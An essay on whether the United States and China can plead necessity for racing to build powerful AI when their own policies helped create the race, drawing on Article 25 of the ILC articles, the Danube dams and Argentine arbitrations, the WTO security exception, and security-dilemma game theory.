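# Self-created emergencies in national AI strategy: can states that helped start an AI race plead necessity?

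## The necessity plea for racing and the objection to it

A self-created emergency is a danger that a person or government helped to cause and then cites to justify doing something it would otherwise have no right to do. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over such cases, mostly ones involving individuals, such as a man who picks a fight and then kills in self-defence. The same problem now arises in national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China develop the most capable AI systems, and American politicians and company executives commonly describe the two countries as being in a race. Some of them concede that the race is dangerous but argue that the United States must run it anyway because China will.

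A plea of necessity is the claim that an otherwise wrongful or reckless act was the only way to avert a grave danger. In an AI race, the danger is that a rival state pulls far ahead, and the reckless act is building very powerful systems faster, or with less checking, than a government would accept if it had no rival. The objection is that the states pleading necessity partly created this danger themselves. American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, American proposals for a crash national AI programme and Chinese industrial plans may each have made the other side race harder.

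### The plea as Trump states it

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading AI companies should slow down. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump rejected calls for greater oversight. The same month, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, Trump told him that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax and that AI's critics were playing into the hands of opponents, possibly including China.

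None of this quite amounts to a plea of necessity. A man who thinks a risk imaginary needs no special reason for running it.

Trump's position in November was closer to a real necessity plea. On 8 November CBS broadcast an interview with him by the columnist Ross Douthat, recorded after the Republicans had lost both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Trump now said that he did not mind "guardrails", or safety limits on AI, and would work with Democrats on them. But he would not accept regulation that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Douthat asked whether the competition justified accepting the risks. According to Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026), Trump answered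 that Beijing would go on developing the technology regardless, and that falling behind would leave the United States very weak.

Douthat also reminded him that some heads of AI companies speak of a 10 per cent chance that the technology destroys humanity. Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, gives the reply that China will have it, and that the risk is less real than people claim and can be managed. The claim that the risk is manageable denies that there is much to justify. Only the claim that China will build the technology whatever America does is a plea of necessity, and only that claim would still carry weight if the executives' 10 per cent were right.

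The plea has some weaknesses apart from the question of who caused the danger. A plea of necessity fails where a less dangerous course would have worked. Trump told Douthat that China has no guardrails. When Douthat objected that Beijing had those of a totalitarian state, Trump replied that whatever President Xi Jinping says there is law. In an earlier Fox News interview, covered in Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*, he had said that Xi "is the guardrail". But if Xi can order Chinese companies to stop, then an agreement with him is a possible alternative to racing. The AI dialogue the two presidents agreed on in September might one day produce such an agreement.

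Trump says that America is leading and, according to Arab48, that China is about a year behind. The American plea therefore concerns a future danger, the loss of a lead that the president says his country still holds. A year is enough time for a good deal of safety testing. But leads in AI may not last. Abiri (2025) writes in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and concludes that such a short-lived lead is not worth sacrificing safety for. Someone who favours racing could conclude from the same numbers that there is no time to lose. Which of them is right depends on whether a brief lead at the decisive moment would bring lasting power, which the figures do not show.

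### What the plea has to cover

Acceleration means developing or deploying AI faster, or with fewer safety checks, than a state would accept if it had no rival. The comparison matters because a government may have other reasons to go fast. Trump also told Douthat that data centres bring revenue to the places that host them. Vice President J. D. Vance warned a summit in Paris in February 2025 that heavy regulation could kill a young industry. Those are ordinary economic arguments, and their strength doesn't depend on China. The plea of necessity has to justify only the acceleration that they don't, which falls under three headings.

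*Weaker safety testing.* On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reported in December that he still preferred such voluntary safeguards to stricter federal rules. By then Amodei had proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and restrictions on developing or deploying advanced models that fail to meet the requirements. On testing, a plea of necessity would have to justify roughly the difference between these two schemes. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64 per cent thought that AI was developing too quickly. This suggests that the difference is not trivial, although a poll does not show which rules a government should adopt.

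In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its proponents argued that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China, Abiri writes, but it never became law. That December, according to Lautier, Trump signed an order that directs the Justice Department to challenge in court the AI laws of states such as California, and asks his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them.

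*Faster training and deployment.* Here the act in question is mostly a refusal to slow down when people inside the industry ask for it. AI companies supply part of the reasoning. Abiri quotes OpenAI warning the US government in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief these policies share, that a country gains more security by moving a month sooner than by any oversight that could make AI less dangerous. Abiri examines and rejects three premises behind it: that speed yields durable leads, that regulation slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. If Abiri is right that regulation does not slow innovation, the necessity plea is especially weak as a defense of blocking regulation, because blocking or repealing a rule that slows no one cannot avert the danger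 of falling behind.

That objection is to the remedy, since it takes the danger as given and denies that acceleration averts it. The objection from self-created emergency is different and would hold even if Abiri were wrong on every premise. Even if acceleration really is the only way for the United States to avoid a deep second place, we would still have to ask how it got into that position.

### Justification and excuse

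A person who pleads necessity may be offering a justification or an excuse. Someone who offers a justification claims that the act was right. For example, anyone ought to break down a door to save a child from a fire. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies being to blame for it. A bank clerk who gives a robber her colleague's home address at gunpoint wrongs the colleague, but few people would condemn her.

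Governments that plead the AI race seldom specify whether they are offering a justification or an excuse, and the two require different evidence. Acceleration is justified only if it threatens less harm than it prevents and no milder course is available. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three risks: a country that races may lose; racing may make war more likely by speeding up military automation and unsettling the balance of power; and humans may lose control of AI. Loss of control would harm everyone, including the country that raced and countries with no AI industry, so a government cannot justify acceleration by counting only what it would suffer from a Chinese victory.

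To be excused, the government need only show that nobody could reasonably have expected it to hold back under such pressure. But an excuse fits the clerk, who has a few seconds and a gun at her head, much better than it fits a cabinet with advisers, intelligence services and months to deliberate. It has some force for a cabinet too, since leaders answer to voters and fear of a rival can narrow what is politically possible. Still, the excuse weakens with repetition, because a government that makes the same choice every year has had time to look for a way out.

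Whether acceleration is right or merely excusable also matters to other countries. If it is right for the United States, it is right for any state in the same position, and China could make the same argument. Trump has proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins, and a Chinese official who believed him could plead necessity on the same grounds. Each government would then be acting rightly by its own account, while together they produced the danger that each cites. If acceleration is merely excusable, other countries still have a legitimate complaint against it, and the state that accelerates still has a duty to get out of the situation as soon as it can.

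### Prior fault

Suppose a woman burns garden rubbish beside her house on a dry, windy day, though her neighbour has begged her not to. The house catches fire, flames block her way to the street, and she breaks down the neighbour's back door to escape. If lightning had started the fire, nobody would blame her for breaking the door, though she might owe the neighbour a new one. But she started it through her own carelessness, which is an example of prior fault, meaning earlier blameworthy conduct that helped produce the danger she now pleads as a justification or excuse.

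It is less obvious what her fault changes. It does not seem to change what she ought to do once the flames reach the stairs, since nobody thinks she should stay and burn. So one might conclude that she was still right to break the door, but that she is to blame for the bonfire and must answer for everything that followed from it, including the broken door. On a harsher view, called forfeiture, she loses the plea altogether and counts as a housebreaker, as if there had been no fire. That seems fitting if she lit the fire as a pretext for getting into the house, but excessive if she was merely careless.

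The verdict also changes with other details of the story. If she switched on a lamp and hidden bad wiring caused the fire, she contributed to the danger but did nothing blameworthy. A contribution is a causal share in the danger, with or without fault. If her lodger lit the bonfire while she was at work, someone else created the danger, unless she knew he had a habit of lighting them and let him carry on. If the neighbour had stacked petrol cans against the fence, she and the neighbour share the fault.

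The AI race differs from this story in two ways. First, by the time the woman reaches the door, her bonfire has already caused the emergency and she can do nothing about it, whereas a state may still be contributing to the danger it pleads. A government can plead the danger of a Chinese lead while taking new steps that drive China to hurry, and it is free to stop taking them. Second, the fire spreads without anyone deciding that it should, whereas Washington's actions affect the danger only through decisions made in Beijing, and Beijing is responsible for those.

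In international relations, a security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. This can happen even if neither government wants a contest, and each can sincerely describe its own steps as defensive and the other's as a threat.

Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could set off an intense dilemma of this sort, because some people believe that the first country to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive work, could dominate the world. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they advise the United States not to provoke such a race. If they are right, part of the danger described in the American plea does not exist yet, and American conduct will help determine whether it ever does. Trump, however, told Douthat that he had discussed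 superintelligence with Xi and that Xi was keenly interested in it. This is one leader's report of a private conversation, and Trump uses the word for advanced AI in general. An order he signed on 29 September requires federal agencies to do the same in official communications where the law permits. Xi could therefore be eager for advanced AI without racing toward superintelligence in Rendall and colleagues' sense.

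### Four questions for each state

Whether the objection succeeds against the United States, or against China, depends on four questions:

1. Did the state's conduct contribute substantially to the danger it pleads?
2. Was that conduct blameworthy?
3. Is the state that pleads necessity the one that contributed?
4. If so, what does it lose?

Without the word "substantially", the objection would apply to every state in the race, because any two rivals affect each other and almost every policy of a great power gives its competitor some reason to hurry. If the race would have looked much the same without a given policy, that policy is a poor reason to deny a state the plea.

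Blame depends on what officials knew and what else they could have done at the time, however badly things went afterwards. A government might have had good reason to keep advanced chips from a foreign army and still have sped up the race by doing so. It would then be in much the same position as the woman with the bad wiring.

Who contributed to the race matters even though the same two states appear on both sides of the argument, because states act through successive governments, and one president may plead necessity over a danger that another helped to create. Private companies complicate the question further. When an American firm tells Washington that China is about to overtake the United States, the firm may intensify the race without any action by the state, at least until officials adopt the warning as policy.

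The most severe penalty for a state that contributed to the emergency would be to lose the necessity plea entirely. International law comes close to this, since Article 25 of the United Nations' articles on state responsibility denies the plea to a state that has contributed to the situation of necessity. A milder rule would let the state keep its plea but require it to show that it is trying to reduce the danger, or to make some reparation to the countries that its acceleration has put at risk.

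## What international law says when a state helped cause its own emergency

Article 25 is one of 59 articles on state responsibility adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a body of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly. The articles are not a treaty, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had accepted the conditions in an earlier draft of Article 25 as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) collects the articles, the Commission's commentary and extracts from the decisions that applied them.

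The legal plea of necessity is narrower than the one Trump makes on television. A government can invoke Article 25 only if it has broken an obligation to other states. It then argues that an emergency made the breach lawful for as long as the emergency lasts.

The Commission worried that states would abuse the plea of necessity. Its commentary cites the events of 1914, when Germany occupied Belgium and Luxembourg and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. The Commission therefore worded the article to prohibit a state from invoking necessity unless it meets all the conditions. The ICJ added that the state is not the sole judge of whether it has met them.

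### The conditions of the plea

The state must be protecting an essential interest, which need not be its own survival. In 1967 a Liberian tanker, the Torrey Canyon, ran aground outside British waters and leaked oil towards Cornwall. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. Britain offered no legal argument and nobody protested, but the Commission treats the episode as a precedent for necessity. A government could plausibly argue that keeping up with a rival in AI is essential to its military security, so this is probably the easiest condition for a racing state to meet.

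A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest, and fear of a possible danger is not enough. The ICJ has accepted that a distant peril can be imminent, but only if it is already "certain and inevitable". The Commission allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Trump pleads that the United States might lose a lead he says it still holds, and nobody can show that this loss is certain.

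The breach must also be the only way to protect the interest. The plea fails if other lawful means are available, even if they cost more or are less convenient, and the Commission notes that these include cooperation with other states. This may be the hardest condition for the United States or China to meet, since their presidents agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026.

Taken literally, the "only way" requirement would defeat nearly every plea of necessity, because a government in a crisis can almost always do something else. In its *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010), a committee at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's forum for claims by foreign investors against states, set out some milder readings without choosing among them. On one reading, a state can still plead necessity if every alternative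 would have involved a breach at least as serious. The committee also asked whether a state must choose a lawful measure that is 50 per cent likely to be 60 per cent effective over an unlawful one that is 90 per cent likely to be 90 per cent effective.

A government might argue that racing is more likely to work than an agreement with its rival, though nobody knows the odds. In *Necessity in International Law*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Manton (2016) argues that a state can't plead necessity if a lawful alternative meets a minimum threshold of effectiveness, even if the unlawful measure would have worked better. Manton also defends judging the alternatives with hindsight, since the state harmed by the measure is usually innocent and shouldn't bear the consequences of a mistaken guess.

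The breach also must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it wrongs or of the international community as a whole. According to the Commission, the interest the state protects must outweigh all the others on a reasonable assessment, not merely from that state's point of view. Acceleration is hard to justify under this condition if it makes humans more likely to lose control of AI, since losing control would harm every country.

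States cannot plead necessity for breaching certain obligations. Some treaties on the conduct of war exclude the plea, and under Article 26 no emergency excuses a breach of the most basic prohibitions, such as those on genocide and aggression. A government that bombed a rival's data centres to stop it from reaching superintelligence first could not plead necessity under Article 25.

### The bar on states that contributed

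Even a state that meets all these conditions loses the plea under Article 25(2)(b) if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The article sets no minimum level of contribution, but the Commission wrote in its commentary that the contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral".

Two neighbouring articles deal with the same problem in milder words. Article 23 covers force majeure, where an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible for a state to comply, as when a storm blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace. Article 24 covers distress, where an official has no other reasonable way to save lives in their care, as when a captain shelters from a storm in a closed port. A state's own conduct defeats either plea only if the situation is "due" to that conduct, alone or with other causes. The Commission explained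 that contributing to force majeure is not enough to lose the plea, because a state may have contributed unwittingly, through something it did in good faith and would do differently in hindsight. It accepted that a state pleading distress will often have contributed indirectly to the situation, but it gave priority to saving lives.

The Commission made no such allowance for necessity, which, it wrote, "needs to be more narrowly confined". The drafting history supports a strict reading. The 1980 drafts used the word "contributed" in the articles on force majeure, distress and necessity. By 2001 the Commission had replaced it in the first two and kept it for necessity.

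It is hard to tell how much stricter the rule on necessity is in practice, because the Commission used the word "substantial" about force majeure too. The main difference seems to concern good faith. The woman who switched on a lamp and set off a fire through hidden bad wiring would keep her plea under the wording for force majeure, but she might lose it under Article 25, because switching on the lamp was hardly peripheral to the fire.

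### Hungary and the Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned its share of the work because it feared harm to the environment and water quality. When the dispute reached the ICJ, Hungary pleaded necessity.

The Court accepted in its 1997 judgment that customary law allows a plea of necessity, but found that Hungary had not met the conditions for one. The dangers were neither sufficiently established in 1989 nor imminent. Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and negotiations already under way might have led to a review of the project and an extension of its deadlines. On this reasoning, talks between Washington and Beijing would count against a plea of necessity by either government, at least if the talks had a real prospect of slowing the race.

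The Court added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity in any case, because it had "helped, by act or omission" to bring the situation about. Hungary had known of the environmental risks when it signed the treaty. It had asked to slow the works and later to speed them up, shortly before it abandoned them.

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) is the leading judgment on whether a state can plead necessity when it helped cause the emergency, but the Court's reasoning on the point is thin. Manton complains that the word "helped" gives little indication of how much contribution rules out the plea. Diamond (2021), in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, finds the connection between the Court's phrase and the facts unclear, and notes that Hungary disputed how well it had understood the risks. The Court also did not need to decide the point, because it had already rejected Hungary's plea on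 other grounds. The International Law Commission nevertheless cited the judgment as its authority in 2001, while setting what looks like a higher threshold for ruling out the plea.

### The Argentine arbitrations

The most thorough test of the rule was in Argentina. Wilson (2012) describes the background in *The Enron v. Argentina Annulment Decision*. From 1991 Argentina fixed its peso at one US dollar, sold off state companies and signed treaties that protected foreign investors. By the early 2000s unemployment had risen to nearly 25 per cent and the country had defaulted on its debt. In January 2002 an emergency law ended the fixed rate and converted dollar contracts into pesos, and most foreign investors lost about two-thirds of their income.

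Enron and other companies had bought into Argentina's gas industry after the government promised to calculate their tariffs in dollars. They brought claims under the US-Argentina investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity. A separate tribunal heard each claim, and no tribunal had to follow another's decision.

The CMS tribunal ruled first, in 2005. It thought that the crisis had both domestic and international roots, as most such crises do, and asked whether Argentina's contribution was substantial. It found that it was, because government policies that took shape in the 1990s had "significantly contributed" to the emergency. The Enron and Sempra tribunals reached the same result in 2007 in nearly identical words. Argentina blamed outside forces and the investors blamed the government, and both tribunals said that the truth lay somewhere in between. They inferred from this that Argentina's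 contribution was substantial, but a contribution can fall between none and all without being substantial.

In 2006 the LG&E tribunal had reached the opposite result, excusing Argentina for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, mainly under an emergency clause in the treaty but with support from Article 25. It found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. Manton objects that the tribunal expected the investor to prove the contribution, when a state that pleads necessity ought to prove that it meets the conditions.

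Other tribunals took up the question later:

| Case | Did Argentina's contribution defeat its plea? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | Yes | Government policies from the 1990s onwards contributed significantly |
| LG&E (2006) | No | No serious evidence of a contribution |
| Enron (2007) | Yes, but a committee annulled the finding in 2010 | Causes inside and outside the country had combined |
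| Sempra (2007) | Yes | Same reasoning as in Enron |
| Continental (2008) | No, under the treaty's emergency clause | The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had supported the policies |
| National Grid (2008) | Yes | Policies had left the country open to outside shocks |
| Impregilo (2011) | Yes, by a majority | Well-meant but ill-conceived policies are enough |
| Urbaser (2016) | No | The state neither aimed at the emergency nor must have known it would result |

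Diamond counts only LG&E and Urbaser as decisions in which Argentina passed the test in Article 25(2)(b). The tribunals heard much the same arguments, and they disagreed less about what had happened in Argentina than about what the law required. Anyone who wants to use Article 25 as a model for the AI race therefore has to say which interpretation they mean.

The tribunals that ruled against Argentina consistently treated the state as responsible for the acts of successive governments. The CMS tribunal noted that the crisis was not the work of one administration, and the Enron tribunal said that "still the State must answer as a whole". By that standard, Trump could not disown the 2022 chip controls on the grounds that his predecessor's government introduced them, and Xi could not disown the plans of earlier Chinese leaders.

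### Cause or fault

After Enron won its case, Argentina asked ICSID to annul the award. The annulment committee could not retry the case and could only strike down findings with certain serious defects, such as a tribunal's failure to apply the law at all. It found that defect in the ruling that Argentina had contributed to its own crisis.

The ICSID committee first considered the "most literal interpretation" of Article 25(2)(b), under which a state cannot plead necessity if there is "any causal link at all" between its conduct and the emergency. The size of the state's contribution, its fault and its ability to foresee the result are all irrelevant on this reading. The committee did not endorse it, and observed that the Enron tribunal had apparently not adopted it either, because the tribunal had described the rule as a way to stop a party from profiting from its own fault.

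The committee also asked, if the rule requires fault, whether the state must have intended to bring about the emergency or whether recklessness, negligence or some lesser fault would be enough. It left the question open but criticized the tribunal for never addressing it. The tribunal had relied on an economist, Sebastián Edwards, who blamed the crisis chiefly on Argentina's "misguided" policies, and had gone straight from his opinion to the legal conclusion. In the committee's view, the tribunal should have established the facts, worked out what the law means by a contribution, and then applied that meaning to the facts.

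In an argument about AI, too, it would be easy to treat a causal link as proof of contribution. Suppose economists showed that American chip controls had made China spend more on its own chip industry. Whether the United States had "contributed" in the sense of Article 25 would still depend on how large the effect was and, if fault matters, on what officials intended or should have foreseen.

Later tribunals have given different answers to the committee's question. The Impregilo majority held that a state can contribute to an emergency without planning it, because requiring a plan would mean accusing several successive governments of bad faith. The Urbaser tribunal required that the state either directed its actions towards the emergency or was bound to know that its policies would lead to one. It accepted that years of Argentine policy had left the country vulnerable but did not think this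 had caused the emergency.

Manton would narrow the bar further, so that a state loses the plea only if it meant to create the emergency or knew that its acts were virtually certain to do so. One reason is that the bar has little basis in practice before the Argentine cases. In a 1905 arbitration, for example, Venezuela kept what was in substance a plea of necessity even though its own "grave error" of granting a French company a concession on disputed land had led to the trouble.

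The stronger reason is that the bar can have cruel results. West Germany made this point at the UN in 1980 with a variation on the Torrey Canyon case. It asked whether a coastal state that had carelessly failed to put lights on a newly discovered reef should have to let the oil come ashore after a tanker struck it. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who first drafted the article, had similar doubts about applying the bar to a government whose lax financial policy contributes to a crisis that puts the country in extreme danger.

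Manton adds that barring states from pleading necessity when they contributed to the emergency does little to deter bad policy, because ordinary citizens suffer most in a crisis and the officials who caused it often escape the consequences. The state is usually the main victim of its own emergency, so it hardly benefits from having caused it. Even if its plea succeeds, it may still owe compensation to the states it harmed.

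These arguments work well for Argentina, which gained nothing from its crisis, but they are less convincing for an AI race. A state that provokes a race may also win it, or at least expect to, and its companies may profit in the meantime. It would be premature to excuse such a state on the grounds that it is the main victim of the emergency. Manton's test would also, awkwardly, let both governments plead necessity however reckless they had been, because almost nobody thinks either set out to create the danger it now cites.

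Diamond examines the problem through the 2020 pandemic. A state that prepared badly for an outbreak, or broke its reporting duties, will usually have made the emergency worse, so it could almost never plead necessity. The AI race presents the same difficulty, because two great powers watching each other closely will each have done something to alarm the other. If any substantial contribution counts, neither could ever plead necessity against the other, even over a danger for which its rival was mostly responsible. Article 25(2)(b) does not require a comparison of contributions. In a case that French and Spanish water companies brought against Argentina, the tribunal pointed out that the article uses the word "contribute" and not "cause", so the plea fails even if others contributed too.

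Nothing in Article 25 or the commentary limits the bar on states that contributed to their own emergency to deliberate acts, so Manton's position is a proposal to change the rule, or at least to read it against its wording. It is unclear how often the bar has decided a case, because in Gabčíkovo, CMS and Enron the judges also found that the state had other options, and failing any one condition defeats the plea.

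### The WTO's security exception

States can also write emergency clauses into treaties, and these may be less strict than Article 25. The investment treaty between the United States and Argentina, for example, allowed measures "necessary for" public order or essential security interests and did not mention whether the state had contributed to the emergency.

The Enron and Sempra tribunals read the conditions of Article 25 into the emergency clause of the US–Argentina investment treaty, so Argentina failed under both. In 2007 the committee that reviewed the CMS award called this an error, because the two provisions have different content and operate differently. The ICSID committee that reviewed the Enron award declined to decide the question. The Continental tribunal kept the clause separate from Article 25 but still asked whether Argentina had acted reasonably. If the CMS committee was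 right, a state that contributed to its own emergency may lose the necessity plea under customary law but still have a defence under a treaty.

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

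A WTO panel interpreted the WTO's security exception in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and other markets. Russia replied that the conflict between the two countries since 2014 was an emergency and that no panel could review its judgement. The panel held that it could review whether an emergency existed, and it found that one did. It treated who bore international responsibility for the emergency as irrelevant. Russia won on the exception even though many governments blamed it for the conflict.

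On this point the trade rule is almost the reverse of Article 25(2)(b). The difference may be justified, because a trade panel that had to settle who started a conflict would be deciding questions of war and peace, for which it has neither the mandate nor the evidence. But the panel said that members must use the exception in good faith and not as a way around their trade obligations, so a state that manufactured a crisis as a pretext for protecting its industries could still lose. The panel also thought that ordinary political or economic disputes fall short of an emergency. In December 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that an emergency justified tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the American government refused to accept the ruling.

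### Which obligations a racing state might breach

Trade rules are the clearest candidate. In December 2022 China filed a WTO complaint against American controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It cited, among other rules, the GATT's general ban on export restrictions and its rule against treating one member worse than another. The United States answered that the WTO should not judge matters of national security. China's filing was a request for consultations, the stage before a panel, and no ruling appears to have followed.

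The United States would base its defence on Article XXI, not Article 25. It could argue that its rivalry with China is an emergency in international relations, which is doubtful, or that the chips would supply a foreign military, which Article XXI lists separately and which requires no emergency. A panel that followed the 2019 ruling would have no reason to ask whether the United States had helped create the danger.

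If the United States fell back on Article 25, the timing of its measures would matter. The 2022 controls cannot have contributed to the danger they were meant to meet, because that danger came first. But they could have contributed to the danger that Washington cites in 2026, which would count against a plea of necessity for anything it does now. If China's retaliation breached trade rules, a plea of necessity from China would raise the same question of whether its own conduct had contributed to the danger.

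*The duty to prevent cross-border harm* comes closer to Trump's plea, since it could apply to weak safety testing. Under customary law, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other countries. The duty grew out of pollution disputes, such as the Trail Smelter arbitration over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. A government arguably breaches it by letting companies release a model that helps someone make a pathogen that spreads abroad.

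It is far from settled whether the duty applies this broadly. The Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover activities that risk causing harm through their physical consequences, and it is debatable whether training or releasing software is such an activity when another person does the damage. No international court appears to have applied the duty to an AI system.

Even if the duty did apply, Article 25 might never apply. The duty requires reasonable care, so a government would argue that its care was reasonable given what China was doing. The rivalry would then help determine whether the state had breached the duty, and the bar on states that contributed to the emergency would not apply at that stage. The Commission warned that Article 25 is not meant for conduct that the obligation itself already regulates. A court could still count a state's earlier conduct against it when deciding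 what was reasonable, but no rule requires this.

Most acceleration breaches no international obligation. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a treaty that fixes how much testing a model needs before release or how fast companies may train the next one. The standards Trump agreed with technology executives in September 2026 are voluntary, and his order against state AI laws concerns the division of power within the United States. A government that refuses to slow down is mostly doing what international law allows, so it needs no legal plea.

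Only a moral plea remains. Article 25 can't settle whether that plea succeeds, but the reason it is strict is relevant. A state that breaks an obligation in an emergency shifts part of the burden onto another state, usually one that did nothing to cause the emergency. Kenya and Brazil are in that position, because they bear some of the risk of an AI race they did not start. This is much less true of the United States and China when either pleads necessity against the other.

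## How one state's defensive move can start a race

Accusing a state of prior fault requires a claim that its actions helped cause the emergency. The security dilemma explains how this could happen, since a step that Washington took for its own safety may have made Beijing hurry, or the other way round. John Herz named the dilemma in 1950 and traced it to the lack of any authority above the groups that fear one another. A year later, the British historian Herbert Butterfield argued that a government feels its own fear vividly but cannot feel the fear it causes in others, and that because it knows it means no harm, it mistakes their alarm for malice.

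*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry, so each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay. Two states face the same problem, called an assurance game, when each prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if the other races. Jervis noted that a mistaken suspicion can ruin the hunt. When a hunter voices his doubts, the others have reason to think he is about to leave, so they become more likely to leave themselves, which gives him a real reason to go.

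Governments face a harder problem than hunters do because they cannot bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may not be in ten years. Their precautions also threaten others, which private precautions seldom do. A homeowner who puts bars on his windows does not threaten his neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Its foreign secretary thought this harmless to Germany, since no victory at sea would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that the same navy could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

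Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The officer who wrote it compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never considered the case in which neither country built. Trump leaves out the same case when he says that China will develop AI regardless.

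### Rivals who want safety and rivals who want more

Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasts two models of how a rival reacts when a state arms. In the spiral model, both sides mostly want safety, so threats provoke the rival and concessions calm it. A spiral is a series of hostile responses that leaves both states less secure than when they began. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and already knows that its opponent is peaceful, so it sees concessions as weakness and stops only when it meets firmness. A government that acts on the wrong model will frighten a peaceful rival or encourage an expansionist one.

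Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, calls a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than safety. He argued that the spiral and deterrence models left out an important kind of rival, a state that is both greedy and insecure. Threats give such a state more reason to arm, while concessions may tempt it to push further. Glaser added that a threat can lead a rival to arm without changing any leader's mind, by strengthening the faction that already wanted to. A wish to expand doesn't prove greed, because a government may want to expand out of fear. Evidence that Beijing wants to lead the world in AI therefore doesn't settle which model fits it.

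Many writers had blamed arms spirals on psychological bias. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) modeled an arms race between states, each unsure what the other wants and what the other believes about it. He showed that a military buildup gives even an unbiased rival good reason to be more afraid.

A state that arms only for safety can still give its rival good reason to be more suspicious. Suppose Southland thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival, Northland, is greedy. Greedy states always arm, and states seeking only safety arm half the time. Out of 100 possible Northlands, 30 are greedy and arm, and 35 of the other 70 arm as well. Once Northland has armed, Southland should therefore put the chance of greed at 30 in 65, or about 46 per cent. That estimate is correct on the evidence Southland has, even if Northland wanted only safety.

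The same reasoning lets a peaceful state reassure its rival by declining to arm. Kydd observed that this works only if the restraint carries some military risk, because an aggressive state would copy a gesture that carried no risk. He found that weak states, and states that would lose a great deal from racing and war, are the most likely to try it.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, each choose between restraint and racing to build powerful AI. Each gets 10 if both restrain, 7 if it races alone, 3 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each country prefers restraint if the other restrains (10 against 7) and racing if the other races (3 against 0), so this is an assurance game.

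Southland has to guess what Northland will do. Call p the probability, in Southland's judgement, that Northland races. Then:

- Restraint is worth 10(1 − p) to Southland.
- Racing is worth 7(1 − p) + 3p, which comes to 7 − 4p.

Restraint wins as long as 10 − 10p is greater than 7 − 4p, which means as long as p is below 0.5.

At first Southland trusts Northland fairly well and puts p, the chance that Northland will race, at 0.2. Restraint is worth 8 and racing 6.2, so Southland restrains. Northland is still nervous and bans the sale of a vital component to Southland, in what it sees as a precaution. Southland reads the ban as a sign that Northland is getting ready to race, and p rises to 0.6. Restraint is now worth 4 and racing 4.6, so Southland races. Northland would then get 3 by racing and 0 by restraining, so it races too. Each country ends up with 3, when each would have had 10 if both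 had restrained.

Northland's ministers can now truthfully tell their parliament that Southland is racing and that holding back alone would be the worst outcome. Their fear has come true because they acted on it. Lifting the ban might not stop the race, because Southland can now see that Northland is racing and no longer needs to infer it from the ban.

A milder act that raised p only to 0.4 would have made Southland warier, but Southland would still have held back, so the act would have had no visible effect. If a later Northland government then did something equally mild that raised p to 0.6, it would seem to have started the race by itself, although its predecessor had caused half the increase.

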